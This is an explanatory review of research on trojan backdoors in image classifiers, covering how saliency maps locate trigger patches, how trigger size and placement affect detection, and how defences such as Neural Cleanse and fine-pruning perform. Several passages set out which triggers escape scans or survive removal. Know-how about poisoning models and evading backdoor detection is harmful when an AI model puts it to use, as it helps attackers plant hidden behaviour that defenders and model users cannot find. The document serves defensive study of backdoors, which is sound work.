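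Saliency maps are hard to check because nobody knows which pixels an ordinary network used. If it labels a photograph "harvester", the machine, the hay or the sky might have contributed. A trojan removes most of this uncertainty. When adding a yellow square to the corner changes the label from "harvester" to "tench", the square is almost certainly the cause, so a good map should mark it. In Lin and colleagues' example, the map marked the hay instead.

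### Two scores and seven methods

Lin and colleagues ran an edge detector over each map and drew the smallest box that contained all the edges. With $B_T$ for the true box around the patch and $B'_T$ for the marked box, the first score is the overlap of the two:

$$\text{IOU} = \frac{|B_T \cap B'_T|}{|B_T \cup B'_T|}$$

The first score is 1 if the boxes match exactly and 0 if they don't overlap. For the second score, they replaced the pixels inside the marked box with those from the original photograph and ran the network again. The restoration rate, which they call the recovering rate, is the share of images that then get their true label.

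A method can have a low overlap score but a high restoration rate. If a 20×20-pixel patch lies inside a marked 50×50-pixel box, the overlap is only 400/2,500, or 0.16, but replacing the pixels in the box removes the whole trigger. Grad-CAM's results on ResNet-50 with the smallest corner square are close to this example, with an overlap of 0.16 and a restoration rate of 100%. A box around the entire picture would also restore it, so a method can raise its restoration rate by marking too large an area.

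Four of the seven methods use gradients, which measure how much the score of a class changes when a pixel changes slightly:

- Plain backpropagation maps the gradients directly.
- Guided backpropagation discards negative signals on the way back through the network, which gives a sharper picture.
- Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the channels of the last convolutional feature map, then enlarges the result to the size of the picture.
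- Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map.

The other three methods need only the network's outputs. Occlusion slides a window across the picture and records how the output changes. Feature ablation alters preset blocks of pixels, one block at a time. LIME hides many combinations of regions and fits a simple linear model to the results.

### How size and placement affect the maps

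The table gives the restoration rates of plain gradients and LIME for the networks with a grey square and one target label:

| Placement | Square | VGG-16: gradients | VGG-16: LIME | ResNet-50: gradients | ResNet-50: LIME | AlexNet: gradients | AlexNet: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 20×20 | 73% | 98% | 56% | 97% | 98% | 86% |
| Corner | 40×40 | 45% | 75% | 79% | 68% | 73% | 86% |
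| Corner | 60×60 | 24% | 60% | 97% | 81% | 71% | 60% |
| Random | 20×20 | 92% | 93% | 45% | 98% | 88% | 91% |
| Random | 40×40 | 89% | 89% | 55% | 98% | 94% | 88% |
| Random | 60×60 | 84% | 68% | 71% | 69% | 98% | 64% |

On VGG-16 with the trigger in the corner, plain gradients restored 73% of images with the smallest square but only 24% with the largest. The drop is too large to be sampling error, even with only 100 test images, but larger triggers didn't lower the rate in general. On ResNet-50, with the trigger in the same corner, the rate rose from 56% to 97%, and the average over all three networks and both placements is about 74% at every size.

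Lin and colleagues found in individual maps that the marked region followed only the edges of a large patch on VGG-16, but covered the patch in the corner on ResNet-50 and AlexNet. It is unclear why VGG-16 differs. A corner patch has only two edges inside the picture, which might make it harder to draw a box around the whole patch. Consistent with this, plain gradients restored 84% of VGG-16's images when the 60-pixel square was at a random position, but on ResNet-50 they did better when the square was in the corner.

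Placement affects occlusion and feature ablation more predictably. Occlusion restored an average of 70% of images when the 60-pixel square was in the corner and 26% when it was placed at random. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the two methods dividing the picture in fixed steps and blocks, which seldom line up with a randomly placed patch.

They also counted the pixels still altered after restoration. The count rose with trigger size, and they concluded that saliency methods aren't effective at detecting large triggers. This doesn't follow from the count alone, because a square 60 pixels wide has nine times as many pixels as one 20 pixels wide. A method that misses the same fraction of both would therefore leave nine times as many altered pixels in the larger one.

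### Part of a patch can be enough

The low restoration rates on VGG-16 suggest that the remaining part of a large patch can still activate the trojan. The network's ordinary mistakes are unlikely to explain these rates. LIME restored 98% of images on a VGG-16 with only 70% clean accuracy, so the network must have classified most of the test images correctly before they were stamped.

The overlap scores give a rough idea of how much of the patch remained. For plain gradients on VGG-16, the score was 0.54 with the 20-pixel corner square and 0.27 with the 60-pixel one. If the marked box lay entirely inside the patch, 46% of the small square remained, about as many pixels as in a 14-pixel square, and 73% of the large one remained, about as many as in a 51-pixel square. A method that finds a quarter of the 60-pixel patch therefore leaves more trigger pixels in place than a whole 40-pixel patch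 contains.

But the amount of the trigger that remains is not the only factor. In an AlexNet example from Lin and colleagues, the marked box covered a small trigger almost perfectly, yet the few trigger pixels left outside it still caused a wrong answer.

This also makes a large patch harder for a saliency method to find. Suppose any half of the patch is enough to activate the trojan. Hiding any quarter of it then leaves the trojan active, so a method that hides small regions one at a time would score every part of the patch as unimportant. Gradients can fail for the same reason, because they measure the effect of even smaller changes.

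A trojan is therefore not an exact ground truth, because high attack success shows that the patch as a whole causes the answer, but not that the network uses every pixel of it. A map that marks only part of the patch may correctly identify what the network uses and still have low overlap with the patch. The restoration rate avoids this problem because it measures whether the answer changes.

A more direct experiment would take a network trained on the 60-pixel square, test it with progressively smaller pieces of the square, and record the attack success rate for each. Pasquini and Böhme's experiment comes closest, showing that covering some parts of a face trigger mattered more than covering others. Lin and colleagues could have run the more direct test on all 36 networks without any further training.

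### Does LIME reveal the whole trigger?

According to the study's abstract, only a "model-free" approach, meaning LIME, can uncover the entire trigger region. LIME has the highest average restoration rate. It has the highest rate, or ties for it, on 8 of the 18 single-target networks and 14 of the 18 networks with eight target labels. It restores at least 96% of images on 16 of the 18 eight-target networks.

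The claim fails for large patches. Averaged over the three networks and both placements, LIME's restoration rate falls from 94% with the 20-pixel square to 84% and then 67% as the square grows. With a 60-pixel square, LIME has the highest rate on none of the six networks. On VGG-16 with the largest corner square, it restored 60% of images, compared with 64% for feature ablation. That gap is too small to rank the two methods, but LIME left 40% of images misclassified, so it did not uncover the whole trigger.

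Like LIME, Grad-CAM can cover the whole patch. On ResNet-50, it restored every image that carried a 20-pixel or 40-pixel corner square, and Lin and colleagues write that the region it marked completely covered the trigger on that network.

LIME's high rates with eight target labels partly reflect how much of the picture it marks. When the patches differed in shape, its overlap was between 0.13 and 0.18. A box that contains the whole patch and has an overlap of 0.17 has about six times the patch's area. These patches could be 20 or 60 pixels wide. For a 20-pixel patch, the box would be about 49 pixels wide, which is still useful for locating a trigger, but for a 60-pixel patch it would cover about 42% of the picture. Across the single-target networks, LIME's average overlap is 0.43, lower than that of plain gradients (0.46), guided backpropagation (0.49) and guided Grad-CAM (0.51).

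Some of the comparisons also seem to involve very few images. With shapes at random positions, all seven restoration rates on VGG-16 are multiples of a quarter, and all seven on ResNet-50 are multiples of a seventh. We would expect this if only four images counted for VGG-16 and seven for ResNet-50, although Lin and colleagues describe a sample of 100. These two networks account for two of the four cases in which LIME did not lead, so its record of 14 out of 18 may slightly understate how well it did.

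### Attention maps in the factorial experiment

Abad and colleagues used Grad-CAM to compare clean and trojaned networks on CIFAR-10. The trigger was a black square in the top left corner, 8% of the image's width, and the poisoning rate was 2%. In ResNet-152 and VGG-19, the clean and trojaned networks had similar Grad-CAM maps for images without the trigger. When the trigger was added, the trojaned network's map shifted to it, while the clean network's map stayed where it was. The shift was less clear in GoogLeNet.

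AlexNet's Grad-CAM map stayed spread over the whole picture even when the trigger was present, but this is weak evidence about why AlexNet resists trojans. Abad and colleagues note that the trojan worked poorly in AlexNet, so the map may be spread out because the network had not learned the trigger. Grad-CAM may also be poor at explaining AlexNet. On the single-target AlexNets of Lin and colleagues, where attack success was mostly 98% or more, Grad-CAM's average overlap was only 0.23 and it restored about half of the images.

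Grad-CAM maps are also too coarse to show which part of a small patch matters. ResNet-152 reduces a 128-pixel image to a 4×4 grid, so each cell covers a block 32 pixels wide, while the trigger was about 10 pixels wide. The maps are individual examples without scores, but they support the assumption that a working trojan makes the network rely on the patch.

### Patches, styles and natural objects in one network

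Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in a single ImageNet ResNet-50, choosing triggers that people would recognise. Four are patches, such as a smiley face. Four are styles, which redraw the whole picture in a texture such as jaguar fur. The other four are natural objects that already appear in some photographs, so the attacker only changes labels. One of these trojans teaches the network to label photographs that contain a fork as "cicada".

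| Kind of trigger | Attack success for each trigger |
|---|---|
| Patch | green star 98.0%, smiley face 95.8%, clownfish 93.3%, strawberry 92.0% |
| Style | elephant skin 100%, jaguar 98.1%, jellybeans 96.0%, wood grain 82.0% |
| Natural object | doughnut 42.8%, apple 38.7%, sandwich 37.2%, fork 30.8% |

Half of the patch and style trojans work on any photograph, and the other half work only on photographs of one source class. The green star, for example, makes the network classify wallets as orangutans.

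The patches were 64 pixels wide, or 8.2% of the image's area, and Casper and colleagues stamped each on one in 3,000 training images, roughly 430 in all. They placed the patches at random, varied their colours and blurred their edges so that the network couldn't rely on sharp outlines. The attacks still succeeded more than 90% of the time. The poisoning rate of the 36 networks is unknown, but this result shows that a large patch at random positions can work with about 0.03% of the images altered. Size may not be the only reason it worked, since a smiley face is also much more distinctive than a grey square.

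Natural-object triggers succeeded less than half as often as patch triggers, although each object had about twice as many training images. Forks, for example, vary in size, angle and surroundings, while a patch looks nearly the same every time. A photograph of a fork also contains things that point to the photograph's ordinary label.

Clean accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points. The network contained four more trojans that Casper and colleagues kept secret, so the loss per trojan is small. As with the 36 networks, there is no control network that had the same additional training without trojans.

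They also tested 16 saliency methods on the patch trojans, in this ResNet-50 and in a VGG-19. They measured how well each method's map correlated with the true position of the patch, and used a simple edge detector as the baseline. LIME and four other methods were modestly better than the edge detector on average, but only occlusion beat it consistently.

This conflicts with the earlier results for occlusion, which restored only 9% of images on VGG-16 and 15% on ResNet-50 when the triggers were 60-pixel squares at random positions. The difference may come from the scoring. Lin and colleagues reduced every map to a box around its edges, which can discard a blurred but correct hotspot, while Casper and colleagues compared the maps themselves. Window size could also matter, since Lin and colleagues used default settings and acknowledge that other settings might do better. Rankings of saliency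 methods seem to depend on such choices at least as much as on the trigger.

### Can people recognise the trigger?

A saliency map needs a picture that contains the trigger, which someone inspecting a suspicious network may not have. Casper and colleagues therefore tested nine tools that generate pictures from the network alone, designed to push it towards a chosen label. They showed these pictures to 1,000 people, 100 for each tool and 100 for all nine combined. For each trojan, participants saw ten pictures and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

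With the best single tool, people chose correctly 49% of the time. They did slightly better with all nine tools together, but the difference was not statistically significant. None of the tools worked in general for the style trojans. Casper and colleagues warn that a score above 12.5% does not necessarily mean a tool succeeded, because meaningless noise may look more like the right option than the others.

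Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report later results on the same network. A team led by Jieun Yun beat the 49% record with an image generator that it trained to produce effective patches unlike the target class. A second challenge was to identify the four secret triggers, all natural objects:

| Secret trigger | Target label | Attack success | Correct guesses out of five entries |
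|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon | lawn mower | 24.2% | 5 |
| Carrot | drum | 32.2% | 3 |
| Chair | coho salmon | 17.6% | 4 |
| Potted plant | punching bag | 40.0% | 3 |

Yun's team and Angus Nicolson identified all four. Nicolson's method needs a clean network for comparison, because it ranks words by how much more strongly the concept each one names affects a class in the trojaned network than in the clean one.

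A trojan's success rate is a poor predictor of how easily people can identify its trigger. Four competition entries found the chair trigger, which worked only 17.6% of the time, but style triggers that worked 82–100% of the time remained difficult. People can name a chair from a distorted picture, but a texture spread over a whole photograph is harder to distinguish from distortions the tool adds. By the end of the competition, at least one tool had helped people recognise every patch and natural object trigger.

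### Other patterns that activate the trojan

The generated pictures often contained patterns that influenced the network without looking like the trigger. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) studied such patterns in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*. They searched for image changes that altered the output of a noise-resistant version of each trojaned network. A person then picked out conspicuous regions, and the researchers used these regions, or flat squares of their colours, as new patches. Both the original and new patches were 30 pixels wide and appeared at random positions.

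The table gives attack success on networks trained to distinguish two or five ImageNet classes. The hidden-trigger attack is by Saha and colleagues.

| Attack | Classes | Original patch | New patch | Random crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label | 2 | 91.6% | 98.8% | 20.4% |
| Dirty-label | 5 | 72.6% | 89.2% | 11.0% |
| Hidden-trigger | 2 | 94.0% | 99.8% | 14.9% |
| Hidden-trigger | 5 | 74.6% | 82.3% | 14.3% |
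| Clean-label | 2 | 90.0% | 93.8% | 8.2% |
| Clean-label | 5 | 59.0% | 67.9% | 18.0% |

The new patches did better than the original trigger in every case, though some of the differences are small given the test sizes of 50 images with two classes and 200 with five. The comparison also favours the new patches, because the researchers tried several on each network, while the original was a single pattern chosen in advance. Still, quite different patches can clearly work about as well as the original trigger.

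The same procedure did not produce effective patches for clean ImageNet networks, so it doesn't merely exploit a weakness that all networks share. In a study with 15 participants and 50 simpler networks, those who used the method were right 89% of the time about whether a network had a trojan. Those who used saliency maps were right 52% of the time, but their maps were of clean images, which contain no trigger to highlight.

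Many of the new patches had colours from the original trigger. A network trained on a detailed pattern can therefore respond to a plain square of the right colour. With a black and white trigger, however, two noisy patches that looked nothing like it succeeded 88.6% and 83.0% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the trigger itself.

Patches that can substitute for the trigger may be more common when a network's filters are frozen. In their dirty-label and hidden-trigger experiments, Sun and colleagues retrained only the last layer of AlexNet. That layer can't distinguish the trigger from another patch that produces the same features.

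Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, found similar behaviour in ResNet-18 and VGG-19 on small images. They defined the trojan's direction as the difference between the average last-layer features of stamped images and those of clean images. In a ResNet-18 trojaned with a white 3×3 corner patch, they moved the features of 100 clean CIFAR-10 photographs in that direction. The target label's average probability rose from about 7% to 90% when the features moved 60% as far as stamping would have moved them, and to nearly 100% at the full distance.

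This may explain why part of a patch can be enough to trigger the target label. If a fragment moves the features 60% as far as the whole patch does, the network will usually still give that label. A different pattern will also work if it moves the features far enough in the same direction.

Abad, Franch and colleagues also searched for a faint change to each photograph that would produce the target label. The search succeeded 99.8% of the time on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, compared with 97.3% for the original patch. This rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because similar searches can fool clean networks too, and they report no such search on a clean network. A search that ignored the trojan's direction did just as well. Their findings suggest that removing a network's response to the original trigger does not necessarily remove its response to other triggers.

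Despite this tolerance, most patterns don't work. The alternative patterns came from a deliberate search, and even patches cropped at random from the altered pictures succeeded only 8–20% of the time in the experiments of Sun and colleagues. Whether a pattern works depends on the features it produces, and a shifted copy of the trigger can produce less suitable features than a patch that looks completely different. The tolerance is therefore consistent with the CIFAR-10 results of Li and colleagues, in which moving a small trigger by two or three pixels often made the attack fail.

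## How trigger choice affects detection and removal

Saliency maps and mirrored or shrunken test images are useful once the network receives images containing the trigger. Before that, a defender may have only the trained network and some clean images. The best-known way to check a network at that stage is to search for the trigger, so the result depends on the kind of trigger the attacker chose.

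### How Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), start from the idea that a trojan creates a shortcut to its target label. Making a clean network label every photograph "tench" normally takes a large change to each picture. If a trojan already links a small patch to "tench", pasting that patch is enough. The method looks for such a shortcut in three steps:

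1. Pick a label and search for the smallest patch that makes the network give this label to clean images of all the other classes.
2. Repeat the search for every label.
3. Compare the patches and flag any label whose patch is unusually small.

The search uses the stamping formula, but the defender adjusts the mask $M$ and the pattern $\Delta$ while the network stays the same. For a candidate label $y$, it minimises

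$$\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x'),\,y\big) + \lambda\,\|M\|_1$$

over the clean images. The term $\|M\|_1$ is the sum of the mask's values, which for an opaque patch is the number of pixels it covers. A larger $\lambda$ favours smaller patches, and Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that the patch still works on more than 99% of the images.

The last step turns each patch size $s_y$ into an anomaly index. With $m$ for the median size over all labels,

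$$A_y = \frac{|s_y - m|}{1.4826\cdot \text{median}_k\,|s_k - m|}$$

The index's denominator measures how much patch sizes typically vary, and one extreme value hardly affects it. Wang and colleagues flag a label if its patch is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. The test assumes that most labels are clean, so it isn't designed for trojans with 1,000 targets.

They tried the method on six trojaned networks that recognise digits, traffic signs or faces. All six had an index above 3, while the clean versions stayed below 2. The network most like those in the ImageNet experiments has the layers of VGG-16, takes 224×224 inputs and recognises 65 people. Its trigger was a white 24×24-pixel square in the bottom right corner. The search found a patch in the same place with a mask size of 171 pixels, compared with 576 for the original.

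### Why small triggers stand out

Suppose a network has ten classes, and the nine clean labels need patches of 70 to 110 pixels, in steps of 5. If the search finds a 15-pixel patch for the target label, the median is 87.5, the denominator is 18.5 and the index is 3.9. If it finds a 60-pixel patch, the index is 1.5 and the network passes, even if the trojan works equally well. In this example, the network passes if the target label's patch is larger than about 50 pixels.

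Wang and colleagues measured the cutoff by enlarging a white square on 32×32 images of traffic signs. The index fell below 2 once the square was wider than 14 pixels, or 19% of the image's area. The largest detectable trigger covered 18% of the image for handwritten digits and 39% for a face network with 1,283 labels. The researchers explain that with more classes, it takes a larger patch to make the model predict a clean label, so a larger trigger can still stand out.

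The grey squares in the ImageNet experiments covered at most 7.2% of the image, so their size alone probably wouldn't hide them from Neural Cleanse. However, I know of no test of it on those 36 networks.

The size of the attacker's patch also matters less for detection than the size of the smallest pattern that activates the trojan. Wang and colleagues scanned a face network from *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* whose optimised trigger was a 59×59-pixel square. They found a pattern in a different part of the image with a mask size of 311 pixels, less than a tenth of the original trigger's size. This fits the evidence that part of a patch, or a different pattern, can activate a trojan. A large trigger is therefore hard to find only if no small pattern has the same effect.

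Clean labels can also have small patches. On the face network with 1,283 labels, the scan flagged 23 clean labels along with the real target. On the face network with the 59-pixel trigger, it flagged one clean label out of 2,621. At these rates, a scan of a trojaned ImageNet network would wrongly flag from zero to 18 labels.

*Pick your Poison* (2023) describes the same problem on CIFAR-10, where the search produced something that looked like an airplane and caused the network to output "airplane". It also notes that the search can get stuck on a poor solution and miss an ordinary patch trojan.

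### The cost of 1,000 classes

Neural Cleanse runs a separate search for each label, so its cost grows in proportion to the number of classes. Wang and colleagues report times for two kinds of face network. More recent figures come from Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, and from *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), which scans classifiers built on CLIP, a model that links pictures and text. The last column extends each time to 1,000 classes:

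| Source of the figure | Classes | Time for a full scan | Time per class | 1,000 classes at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, small face images | 1,283 | 5.2 hours | 15 seconds | 4 hours |
| Wang and colleagues, 224×224 face images | 2,622 | up to 17 days | up to 9 minutes | up to 6.5 days |
| Yu and colleagues | 250 | over 8 days | over 46 minutes | over 32 days |
| *CLIP-Inspector* | 50 | 6 hours | 7 minutes | 5 days |

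The times come from different networks and hardware, so they give only a rough range. A scan that takes several days may be acceptable for one important network, but not for a website that hosts thousands.

Stopping most searches early saves much of this time. On the network with 1,283 labels, Wang and colleagues ran every search for a few rounds, then finished only the 100 most suspicious ones and 100 random ones for comparison. This took 1.3 hours instead of 5.2 and still found the target label, but it also wrongly flagged nine others. *CLIP-Inspector* uses a different search that takes less than an hour for 50 classes. At that rate, 1,000 classes would take up to 20 hours.

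### Removing a trojan by fine-pruning

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, try to remove a trojan without looking for the trigger. The defender doesn't even need to know whether there is one:

1. Run clean images through the network and record the average activity of each channel in the last convolutional layer.
2. Remove the least active channels, one after another, until accuracy on clean images drops by more than a chosen amount.
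3. Retrain the remaining network briefly on clean images.

Pruning can work because some channels respond to the trigger but hardly at all to clean images. Removing them disables the trojan and barely reduces accuracy. Retraining alone may leave these channels unchanged, because a channel that outputs zero for every clean image has a gradient of zero. Pruning alone isn't reliable either, because an attacker who expects it can prepare for it.

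Liu and colleagues tested the method on three tasks:

| Task and trigger | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after fine-pruning | Attack success before | Attack success after retraining only | Attack success after fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, sunglasses | 97.8% | 97.8% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits, background noise | 99.0% | 98.8% | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Traffic signs, sticky note | 84.9% | 87.3% | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

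The 28.8% for traffic signs overstates the remaining effect of the trojan, because this attack counts any wrong answer as a success. Liu and colleagues calculate the rate as the relative loss of accuracy on stamped signs. By that measure, the similar sticker in the *BadNets* experiment had a success rate of 8.9% on a network without a trojan, so perhaps a third of the 28.8% comes from errors that the sticker would cause anyway.

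Fine-pruning doesn't always preserve accuracy. When Wang and colleagues applied it to their own traffic sign network, accuracy fell quickly.

The defender can instead stamp the patch found by the search on a fifth of a set of clean training images, keep the correct labels and retrain for one pass, so the network learns to ignore the patch. On a VGG-style network that identifies 65 people, this lowered attack success from 97.0% to 6.1% and raised clean accuracy from 95.7% to 97.4%. Retraining on clean images alone left attack success at 93.3%.

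In the network with the 59-pixel trigger, however, clean retraining alone lowered attack success from 99.9% to 10.9%. Wang and colleagues suggest that this attack depends on a few specially tuned neurons, while ordinary poisoning changes every layer. The attacker's method of implanting the trojan can therefore affect removal as much as the trigger does.

This network also shows the danger of relying on a substitute trigger. Wang and colleagues pruned the neurons that responded most to the substitute they had found. The substitute's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender who tested only the substitute would have thought the trojan was almost gone.

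### Both defences on the networks of the factorial experiment

Abad and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse and fine-pruning on CIFAR-10. For the patch they used their most successful setting, a green square in the centre with 8% of the image's width and a poisoning rate of 2%. They also tested SSBA and WaNet, the two triggers that cover the whole image. The results of Neural Cleanse were:

| Network | Green patch | SSBA | WaNet |
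|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | found, correct target | found, several targets named | missed |
| GoogLeNet | found, wrong target | missed | missed |
| ResNet-152 | found, correct target | found, several targets named | found, target not identified |
| VGG-19 | missed | found, several targets named | found, target not identified |

The patch was the only trigger whose target Neural Cleanse ever identified correctly. This makes sense, since the method looks for changes confined to a small area.

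Size can't explain why the scan missed the patch in VGG-19. The patch covers only 0.64% of the image, far below the sizes that escaped detection on traffic signs, and the scan caught the same patch in two other networks. The search may have got stuck, or some clean labels may have had unusually small patches too. With ten classes, the median and the typical spread are calculated from only ten numbers, so a few odd labels can change the index considerably. Abad and colleagues don't give the index values, which would help distinguish these explanations.

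Fine-pruning worked better, greatly weakening the patch trojan without a noticeable loss of clean accuracy. Removing 90% of the neurons eliminated the trojan almost completely. The retraining took two passes through the data, a tenth as many as the original training. Retraining without any pruning dramatically lowered the success of SSBA and WaNet, so these whole-image triggers were easier to remove than the patch, though harder to identify.

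Abad and colleagues write that fine-pruning removes the most active neurons, but the original method removes the least active ones. This is probably a slip, since removing the most active 90% of neurons should have badly damaged clean accuracy.

### How size and placement affect other defences

Pang and colleagues compared a dozen defences, mainly on CIFAR-10, with ten trojaned networks per attack. Two of their attacks differ mainly in placement, as one always puts the patch in the same spot and the other moves it around during training. The table shows how well each trojan survived three defences:

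| Defence | Fixed patch: attack success | Random patch: attack success | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 96.7% | – |
| Shrink each test image slightly, then enlarge it again | 91.1% | 28.9% | about −4.4 points |
| Fine-pruning | 10.4% | 58.7% | −0.2 to 0 points |
| Adversarial retraining | 10.1% | 10.5% | about −11 points |

(Adversarial retraining teaches a network to give the right answer despite small, deliberately harmful changes to the image.)

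Fine-pruning reduced the fixed patch's success to about chance level for ten classes, but the randomly placed patch still worked more than half the time. Pang and colleagues don't explain the difference. A network that has to recognise a patch anywhere may rely more on channels that ordinary images also activate, and pruning keeps those. Adversarial retraining removed both trojans but reduced accuracy more than many users would accept.

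Shrinking the image and then enlarging it has the opposite pattern, with almost no effect on the fixed patch. It blurs the patch a little but leaves it in place, unlike the shrinking defence of Li, Zhai and colleagues. Their defence therefore probably worked mostly by moving the trigger.

Pang and colleagues also tested two filters that check each incoming picture. NEO covers parts of the picture to find one that changes the prediction when covered. STRIP blends the picture with clean ones and flags it if the prediction stays the same. With both set to reject 5% of clean pictures, NEO caught 29% of pictures with the fixed patch and STRIP caught 7%, which is hardly better than rejecting pictures at random.

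Enlarging the trigger from 3×3 to 6×6 pixels helped NEO but made STRIP slightly less effective. The STRIP result is surprising because a larger patch should survive blending better. Pang and colleagues note that STRIP doesn't rely on trigger size, which explains why the effect was small but not why STRIP got worse.

Neural Cleanse detected both the fixed patch (average index 3.1) and the randomly placed one (2.4). Larger patches help a defence that covers parts of the picture but hinder one that looks for unusually small triggers, so it is unclear whether they are easier or harder to detect in general.

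### Recent tests on many networks

The fastest recent scanner, by Yu and colleagues, examines only the last layer, where each class has its own weights and a bias, a constant added to its score. During poisoned training, every stamped image pushes the target label's weights towards the features that the trigger produces and raises that label's bias. Instead of searching for a trigger, the scanner looks for a class whose weights or bias differ from those of the other classes. It needs no images and takes about a millisecond, but it can't show what the trigger looks like.

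In tests on more than 5,000 trojaned networks, the detection method caught 97.2% of them and wrongly flagged 0.95% of clean networks. The trojaned networks covered 12 architectures and 20 kinds of trigger, which varied in size, location, colour, shape and texture. None of the older methods in the comparison detected more than about 64%. According to the paper's analysis, a trigger that changes the features strongly tends to enlarge the target label's weights, while a weak one leaves subtler traces, so the signs to look for still depend partly on the trigger.

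Even a false alarm rate below 1% can be a problem when trojans are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 networks on a sharing website has a trojan. Among 100,000 networks, the scanner would catch 97 of the 100 trojaned ones and wrongly flag about 950 clean ones. Only about 9% of its alarms would be correct, so it would be more useful for choosing which networks to examine than for rejecting them outright.

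Other methods have much higher false alarm rates. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) reports a 94% detection rate on face networks at a setting that also flagged half of the clean networks. The test included only ten clean and ten trojaned networks.

The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a programme on trojan detection for several years. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) found that inspecting weights was fast but became much less effective on large, complex networks. Searching for triggers was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the networks grew. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem, because a defender can't be certain that no trace of the trojan remains.

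The largest dataset that Yu and colleagues used has 200 classes. A search in early December 2026 found no evaluation from 2025 or 2026 that reports false alarms on networks with all 1,000 ImageNet classes. It is therefore uncertain how well the high detection rates apply to the networks of Lin, Lee and Celik. Standard scans have missed some newer trojans, so a clean result doesn't prove that a network is safe.

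### Trojans outside the laboratory

Researchers made all the trojaned classifiers described so far for their own experiments. Reese and colleagues call the threat real in their executive summary, but their example is a hypothetical attack on a network intrusion detection system, and they name no actual incident. The lack of a named incident is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because a working trojan barely changes clean accuracy and the classifier's owner may never see the trigger.

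Scanning a network already in use wouldn't by itself show that someone had planted a trojan. Reese and colleagues found that networks often develop "natural" trojans when they learn misleading shortcuts from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker might exploit such a weakness, and a scanner might flag it, although nobody put it there. An investigator would also need evidence of where the trojan came from, such as stamped images in the training data.
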